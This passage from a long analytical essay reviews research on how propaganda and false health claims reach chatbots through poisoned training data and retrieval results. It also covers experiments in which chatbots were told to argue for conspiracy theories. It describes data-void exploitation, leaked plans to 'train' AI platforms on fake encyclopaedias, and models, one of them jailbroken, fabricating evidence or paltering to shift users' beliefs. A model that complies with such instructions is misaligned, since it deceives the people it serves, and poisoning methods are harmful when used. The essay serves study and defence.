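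It is harder to establish whether real propaganda has got into real models. DFRLab looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, especially outside the leading companies. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site, and a year later it held roughly 40,000. That is still very little in an archive that grows by about two billion items a month. Alber and colleagues happened to have estimated that an attack like theirs on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. But their articles were all about vaccines, while the Pravda sites republish whatever pro-Kremlin sources put out.

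An archived page may also never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality text first. DFRLab could not check whether Pravda's pages had reached the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, because that model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. The lab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test produced no text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most pages of a Chinese network called Glassbridge were archived without their text, because it loads through a script that the crawler doesn't run.

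DFRLab concludes that training data has "already been compromised". This is true of the archive, but the evidence is thinner for chatbots, because a model that can recite an article does not necessarily present its claims as true. A model that can finish RT's article from its first sentence may be equally able to finish a fact-check of it, and Llama's base version lacks the later training that shapes what a chatbot will assert.

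### Planting in search results

Retrieval poisoning is also called "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller describes how the attacker fabricates a source and imitates the signs of authority that AI systems look for.

Miller co-wrote a July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos that tested the method's likely effect using a real organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and put questions based on them to five companies' models in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers either endorsed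 the material or treated it as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user anything about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In one of the worst answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

These were models that developers connect to directly. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model tested, which had never been the public ChatGPT, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. The objection is reasonable, since the health tests had already shown how differently Copilot and ChatGPT behave despite using closely related models. But many businesses build on these raw models, and their customers get whatever protection the business adds.

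The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* makes a sharper criticism. It grants that a chatbot asked leading questions about invented stories plays along about one time in six, but denies that Demos showed Russia rigging websites for AI models to read. The dates give this some support, because the foundation is older than ChatGPT and its founder can't have set it up with chatbots in mind, though its operators may have adapted the site since. Hannah Perry, who directs the digital policy hub at Demos, points to hundreds of technical details that make the documents visible to AI systems. But commercial marketers also try to make pages visible in this way, which they call generative engine optimisation, and Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business, so visibility alone doesn't show who the documents were meant for.

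State media are a clearer case of the same problem. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, notes that such outlets are usually free, prolific and multilingual, and so well placed to enter both training data and search results. Suppose the Russian news agency TASS reports a victory that did not happen, and a chatbot repeats the claim. The user receives the same falsehood whatever TASS intended. TASS has tried to deceive its readers, but it has attacked the chatbot only if it published the report partly for chatbots to find, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

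### The dispute over LLM grooming

The evidence that outsiders deliberately groom models comes largely from the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had just over 190 sites. By April 2026, according to Euronews (2026), NewsGuard had counted 370 sites, 286 of them active. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, inferred that the network was likely targeting machines rather than people.

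The theory became famous in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The finding was soon reported as a story about training data, as in the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But a test of chatbots' answers can't establish that the claims came from training data, since many chatbots search the web before answering.

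Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of these used the Pravda link to support a falsehood.

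The number of Pravda links depended on the type of question. Three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and these produced none. Five came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14. The other five closely followed particular Pravda stories that nobody had debunked because the names and places in them were so obscure, and these produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is data voids, topics with little or no coverage from reliable sources, and that a chatbot cites Pravda because its search has found nothing better. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear across all kinds of question.

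That last step is weaker than it looks. A groomer with limited success would succeed first where there was no competition, which is what Alyukov and colleagues observed. They reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, and that someone aiming at voids would choose more carefully. That may be true, but bulk publication is also a cheap way to fill voids that nobody can predict. The evidence is mostly links, so it bears on search and hardly at all on training data. The 416 answers are also less evidence than they seem, because they all come from 13 questions. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and do not rule out that some of the errors were hallucinations.

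### From 33% to 5%

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full set of prompts or scoring rules, for relying on obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it. Later tests indicate how much such choices can affect the results.

The choice of prompts can change the result severalfold. NewsGuard's audits mix innocent questions, leading questions and requests from someone who wants to spread the claim. The Armenian news site CivilNet used a similar mix in 2026 and published the results for each type separately. Its fact-checkers tested the free versions of four chatbots on seven false narratives in Armenian, Russian and English, and collected 504 answers (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). Neutral questions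 produced propaganda in 7.2% of cases and leading questions in 4.2%. When the prompt told the chatbot to write as someone else, such as a pro-Russian analyst, the figure was 53.3%.

The pooled rate for these answers is about 21%, but an honest user would meet the falsehoods about a third as often, and a propagandist more than twice as often. The role-play prompts are jailbreaks or close to it, so they measure what a user can extract rather than what an outsider has planted. An audit of grooming should leave them out of its headline figure.

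How answers are scored can make just as large a difference. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press ignores. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%, so by this measure they were about equally bad. But of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers.

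One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. A scorer who counts any repetition of the claim would mark that answer as a failure, though it may be the best one available. Mistral answered the same question eight times in four different ways, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. A user who asks once sees only one of these answers and can't tell that Mistral also gives the others.

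Alyukov and colleagues' scoring errs in the opposite direction, because it counted an answer against the chatbot only if the answer confirmed the false claim. In about a third of the Pravda citations that did not support a falsehood, the chatbot presented the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one answer identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Someone who is told that reports conflict about an event that never happened has been misled, though less badly than someone who is told that it happened, so the 5% figure is a minimum.

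Timing may also explain some of the gap. NewsGuard's report had been public for weeks by the time Alyukov and colleagues reused five of its prompts. Publishing an audit like this partly removes the problem it measures, because it warns the companies and leads to news coverage, which adds reliable information about false claims that few other sources discuss.

The rates stay low in a bigger sample. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put 6,000 of them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that under 10% of answers aligned with the propaganda even when the question came from a propaganda narrative, and fewer still when it came from the news.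 When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they also questioned it more than half the time. No company did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

This is the best estimate for Ukraine, a subject with an enormous amount of good reporting. It doesn't contradict the Global Disinformation Index, which looked for gaps in reporting and measured how badly chatbots fail where they are weakest, rather than how often they fail over a wide range of questions. A patient with an unusual question about an obscure remedy is closer to the situation the Index tested. The harm such attacks do depends partly on how many people are in that position.

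Rates are much higher in studies that count citations. FDD, a Washington think tank, found in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that major chatbots cited propaganda aligned with American adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers, and more often when the question was biased. Citing an outlet can do harm by making it look respectable. But these figures aren't error rates, because an answer about the Russian government's position on a ceasefire should cite Russian government sources.

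Mistral does poorly in almost every test that includes it. NewsGuard's April 2026 audit found that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods from Russia, Iran and China 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, Euronews reports. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested sixty models on Russian propaganda, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third and Claude models at the top, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (2026). A Claude model did the scoring, with disinformation experts checking it, so Claude's high ranking deserves some caution, though Mistral's result is consistent with the other tests. These companies all face much the same web, with the same planted pages, but some handle it better than others.

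### Who makes a data void

Some data voids already exist, through nobody's fault. No medical journal has studied birch-leaf tea, for example, and the merchant's pages are the first to discuss it. But an attacker can also create a void, most simply by inventing something. Newspapers don't report that a village hasn't been captured unless somebody has said it has, so a fabricated capture starts out with no reliable coverage. If the merchant makes up a scientific-sounding name for a compound in the tea, every page that mentions the compound will be the merchant's.

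In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused a Senate candidate of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the video. The press had written about the candidate at length, but not about the invented event. That gap lasted only until journalists caught up, but even a few days matter when people are already voting.

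The two explanations are compatible, because a data void makes a chatbot vulnerable and grooming is an attempt to exploit that vulnerability. Alyukov and colleagues accept that attackers may target particular voids or create them, and deny only that this happened in their sample. NewsGuard's side has moved closer too. Three months after the audit, one of its co-authors published an article whose subtitle is about propaganda exploiting gaps in online information (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). The two sides still disagree about whether anyone is filling the gaps on purpose, and how well it works.

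Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions, answer much of the question of purpose. Bloomberg reviewed 73 of them. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for networks of imitation encyclopaedias, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people understand politics and how chatbots present it. An English translation of one file, *Projects 2026*, sets targets for a German encyclopaedia that already had over 200,000 pages. Each month, staff were to edit 100 articles, promote them in search engines, and carry out 500 rounds of "training" six AI platforms on them. The plan for Armenia had the same targets and a database of 50,000 pages.

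The files look genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed so, and its reporters used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots existed. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, add that many of the files have no clear author, so some plans may have come from the Russian presidential administration rather than the firm. None of this shows that the plans worked. The figures are the agency's own, and Alyukov and colleagues had observed a year earlier that Kremlin campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. It is also unclear what "training" means here, since outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT. Perhaps staff were only meant to paste articles into conversations, which would have little effect on the answers other users get. The leak also concerns a different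 operation from the Pravda network, so it doesn't establish that network's motives.

One CivilNet result shows how hard it is to trace an error back to an attack. In March 2026, fake videos showed foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, CivilNet asked four chatbots, in three languages, whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. In 11 of 24 answers, the chatbots confidently said yes. These were 11 of the 12 wrong answers that neutral questions produced in the entire study, so most of the danger to an honest user came from a single narrative.

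That looks like a successful planting, and CivilNet presents it next to the leaked plans, but the chatbots may have invented the criticism. In the answers CivilNet quotes, they did not name the artists from the videos. Gemini named a musician and an actress, Claude named another singer, and CivilNet could find no such criticism from any of them. A model that associates most politicians with celebrity critics might give the same answers without any exposure to the videos. To tell planting from invention, the testers would need to know what each chatbot had retrieved, or ask the same question about a leader nobody had targeted.

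The distinction affects which remedies would help. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism and research on neglected subjects, and having search engines warn users when reliable results are scarce. Good reporting can fill a gap left by neglect but not one that a liar has yet to create, although a warning would still be useful in the second case.

### Well-covered subjects in Russian

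A study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga fits neither explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. Only 1% of these hostile citations were to the covert Pravda network, while most were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly.

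These sources seem to appear mainly because the assistant searches for pages in Russian when someone asks in Russian, and the Russian state publishes a great many of them. If grooming were the main cause, one would expect more of Pravda, and probably a rise as the vote approached, which did not occur. Data voids don't seem to be the main cause either, because these sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, not thinly covered ones. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found a similar pattern on a small scale, with Russian state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English.

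The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, so its 34.6% is not a rate of deception. But the assistants rarely told users when a source was state-owned, which leaves a Russian-speaking voter in Riga less able than a Latvian-speaking neighbour to judge what they read. This may be an injustice even if nobody planned it. It can happen without anyone grooming the assistant, and a search for covert networks would miss nearly all of it.

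### Removing what an outsider has planted

Planted web pages are the easier problem to fix. A web host can take the site down, as one did with three imitation encyclopaedias for Armenia that Bloomberg had traced. A search engine can rank the page lower, or the chatbot's developer can block the domain, and the chatbot will then answer without it.

Keeping listed sites out of a chatbot's search results may not improve its answers. The Global Disinformation Index tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers, and with it for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With only 34 pairs, the test could have missed a moderate benefit, but the results show no sign of a large one.

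One likely reason is that a story that begins on a blocked site soon spreads to others, some of them respectable. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results that people labelled for Russian propaganda, found 251 documents supporting a propaganda narrative that a list of domains had missed. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Not all of them are a problem. One was a commentary in a German daily arguing that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia, an opinion people can hold without being influenced by Russia. A filter that caught everything of this kind would suppress one side of an argument.

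NewsGuard reports much better results for its own product. In *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time, while a model with NewsGuard's two filters never did. NewsGuard sells such data, and it chose the test claims from a field in which it tracks false claims professionally. The result suggests that a filter works well on false claims that somebody has already catalogued, but it is weaker evidence that a filter would work on new ones.

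Planted training data is harder to remove. A developer can train the model further to reject a particular claim, or have it search for better sources before answering. DFRLab therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that once the material is in a model's parameters, the only fix is to retrain the model from the start, at great expense. But if Millière is right that further training makes a response less likely without deleting what produces it, the claim may come back in some contexts. Nothing the developer does will change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

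Preventing the problem takes less work than fixing it afterward. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their data before training began, which was possible because investigators had already identified the sites. Nobody has investigated the tea merchant, whose few dozen pages aren't on any government's list and look much like other pages about herbs.

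For sources like these, it helps more if the chatbot says where a claim comes from. The Global Disinformation Index sees no harm in a chatbot reading a state-run site, or even a sanctioned one, as long as the answer names the source and says when nobody more reputable has confirmed the claim. Claude's answer about Volnoye did both. A chatbot could likewise tell the patient that the only pages recommending birch-leaf tea for blood pressure belong to a company that sells it, and that no medical source it found supports them. It can give that answer without detecting that the merchant is lying, but it has to detect how few independent sources support the claim, which is harder when a merchant publishes under several names.

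## Whether a chatbot's false claims change beliefs

A false answer about birch-leaf tea does a patient little harm if the patient doesn't believe it. To find out whether people believe what chatbots write, researchers in several large experiments asked people for their opinions before and after they talked to a chatbot. Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies or candidates, but one was designed to make people believe things that were almost certainly untrue.

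### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against believing it. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true on a scale from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

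The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Among the 1,092 participants, average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A fact-check across the experiments rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a chatbot that argued for them nearly always pushed people away from the truth.

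A rise of 13.6 points moves an undecided person to leaning towards the theory. Few people would stop taking blood pressure tablets because of a leaning, so the very large shifts may matter more. When the chatbot argued for the theory, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points towards it, and when it argued against, 16% moved at least that far away. Costello and colleagues think this may mean that the truth has an advantage when people change their minds a great deal. The scale itself could account for part of the gap, because the average participant started above the middle and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, though the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

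People whose chatbot misled them rated its arguments as stronger, found more new information in them, and came away trusting AI more than people whose chatbot told the truth. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them while the truthful one contradicted them. A developer who relied on users' ratings to detect this kind of deception would therefore miss it. Trust in AI also made people easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and politics made no reliable difference.

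### Persuasion without a jailbreak

The second experiment repeated the first with 814 new participants and the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards intact. This model complied with 97% of the instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory, the same rate as the jailbroken one. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The jailbreak was therefore unnecessary for this purpose, since whoever writes the system prompt could tell the model to mislead people, much as the Australian researchers did with their health chatbots.

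The later experiments changed the instructions and then the models. The table shows what happened when the chatbot had to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it complied | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
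| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Three of the four newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, perhaps because they wrote about twice as much. GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so people who talked to it came to believe the theory less. Claude's compliance is surprising given its refusals in the test of health disinformation, but Costello and colleagues connected to the models directly, wrote the system prompt themselves and let participants choose the subject. It seems hard to predict how a company's models will handle one kind of falsehood from how they handled another.

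In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief when it argued for the theories by about two-thirds, but left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged, at 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

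When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary model's. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The merchant's truthful but misleading report on a dozen tea drinkers is an example.

The merchant is unlikely to include a truthfulness instruction in a chatbot meant to sell tea, so the instruction can protect customers only if the developer builds it into the model in a way that a business can't override. GPT-5.2's behavior suggests this is possible, at least for conspiracy theories.

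### What the correction undid

Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour began at 49, rose to 99 after a conversation with the ordinary GPT-4o, and dropped to 10 after the correction.

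So when corrected, people give up a belief that a chatbot gave them a few minutes earlier, but it is less clear that they would do so under ordinary conditions. The correction came immediately, it answered the exact claims each person had read, and participants had already confirmed they understood that they had probably seen false information. A patient who reads a poisoned answer gets no such notice, and may go months without meeting anyone who knows what the chatbot wrote. Because the researchers rightly corrected everybody, the experiment also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

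### Why a stream of claims persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. It covers 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 British participants by the preprint's count. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made, mostly using another model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

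The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

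That last figure is only a correlation, since the strategies also differed in other ways. A later experiment gives better evidence that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could earn cash bonuses, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching.

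A long reply full of facts probably persuades because the reader can't check them during the conversation. Each claim looks like another reason to believe, so a reader who doubts one still has many left. Costello and colleagues argue similarly that their chatbots persuaded conspiracy theorists as long as the claims looked like facts. The authority of AI seems to matter less. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes an experiment in which chatbots' arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

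If this is right, a conversation should persuade better than an article, because the chatbot can answer each objection with new claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.5 and found that a conversation shifted opinions about 50% more than a 200-word message did. The merchant would therefore probably change a visitor's mind more with a chatbot on the tea company's website than with a short text, provided the visitor was willing to talk to it.

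### Why persuasive models are less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the claims they checked were accurate. But most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%.

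Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then had the chatbot write at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. For the models with downloadable parameters, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Chatbots in those conditions made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of about six claims and 16%.

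David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up, Waldron reports. On this view, the false claims are a by-product and don't themselves persuade people. The study tested this directly by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The model made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when told to supply facts. The test was weak, though, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments also fit this view, since Claude changed people's beliefs more than Gemini or Grok did, with about half their share of false claims.

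Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive, and GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories almost as well when it had to be truthful. The conflict seems to arise mainly when someone wants more evidence for a position than exists, as the merchant does. An honest health service would lose less persuasiveness by insisting on accuracy, because there is plenty of accurate evidence that blood pressure tablets work.

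The method of choosing among candidate replies raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model at home without having to get around a company's refusals.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of conversation could change how people vote. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections.

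In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who initially opposed a candidate moved by about ten points. Americans had presumably already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little. If so, a claim about a remedy nobody has heard of might move people even further, but none of these experiments tested such a claim.

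In the United States, stated votes changed less than ratings did. Participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. These effects are still large compared with those of political advertising, which usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

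Using facts made chatbots more persuasive here too, though less consistently. In Canada, a chatbot that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised stated votes for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it was told not to. For the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, forbidding facts and evidence made no clear difference to stated votes.

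These chatbots were told to stick to the facts, so they were not under attack. They still made false claims, and in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more. The accuracy scores call for some caution because the model that assigned them did not always separate falsehood from bias. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to another praising Trump's integrity, in both cases partly for being one-sided. However, its ratings of a set of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

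A chatbot can persuade a voter, or change someone's mind about a tax, without making them believe anything false. Persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, and whether it becomes manipulation is a separate question. These studies matter for misinformation because they show that a stream of claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true.

### How long the effects last

Some of the change lasts for at least a month. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Vargiu and Nai note that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after the same period. But in the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the study with the debaters, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

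How much this fading helps depends on when people act. A false story that appears once voting has begun, like the one about the Texas Senate candidate, can affect votes even if people believe it for only a week. A patient who stops taking tablets because of a false belief may have a stroke before that belief fades. All three follow-ups also concerned political opinions, which other people and the news keep challenging, whereas a belief about birch-leaf tea may never be challenged.

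### From a changed answer to a changed act

People who rate their belief higher on a slider may not act any differently. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the chatbot, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post against it rose by 22. When the chatbot had argued for the theory, no model clearly increased the number of people willing to post in favour, although Claude, Gemini and Grok had raised belief a good deal.

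Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they say in public, where a false claim could damage their reputation. The new beliefs may also have been shallow, with people willing to give a theory 75 out of 100 in private but not to endorse it publicly. Either way, the result is reassuring about the spread of conspiracy theories, but less so about health, because a patient can stop taking tablets without telling anybody.

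Chatbots can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants signed by going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation about the petition raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

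But there was no detectable correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it got. Supplying facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A rise in belief therefore can't be used to estimate how many people will act on it. By analogy, the merchant's chatbot might have the most effect on patients who already dislike their tablets and want a reason to stop, even if it hardly changes what they believe. However, signing a petition is a small step compared with giving up a medicine, and no experiment could ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade patients to do that.

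### Outside the paid survey

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part and had to exchange at least a few messages with the chatbot. Most people have no reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates exposure to a message from acceptance of it. It finds that people accept messages from chatbots as readily as those from human persuaders, but that it is hard to expose large numbers of people to the chatbots' messages.

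The best evidence from everyday use is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, an AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income when a conversation gave it an opening, and this had little effect on participants' views. One possible explanation is that participants saw few of the arguments, since the assistant mentioned the subject in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. But the effect was no larger in the groups of participants who were more likely to have received the arguments. Those groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each participant talked to the assistant. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a ten-point effect in a survey will carry over to ordinary use.

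Suspicion can also weaken persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased. But participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and many still shifted their views. The basic income assistant gave no such warning and had little effect, so secrecy alone doesn't make a chatbot persuasive.

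None of these experiments reproduces the situation of a patient whose chatbot has retrieved a planted page. The patient asks a sincere question and gets a short answer containing one false claim, whereas the participants got a sustained argument containing a dozen or more. The evidence about quantity suggests the short answer should be less persuasive. But the patient may also be less resistant, because they want to be told what to do and have no particular reason to doubt the answer, while the participants had an opinion to defend or a theory they had reasons to doubt.

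## How much harm an attack adds

Consequentialists judge an act by comparing its effects with what would have happened otherwise. If the merchant's article leads forty patients to give up their tablets, and thirty of them would have done so anyway after reading some other page, the attack's added harm, or marginal risk, is the ten who would otherwise have kept taking them.

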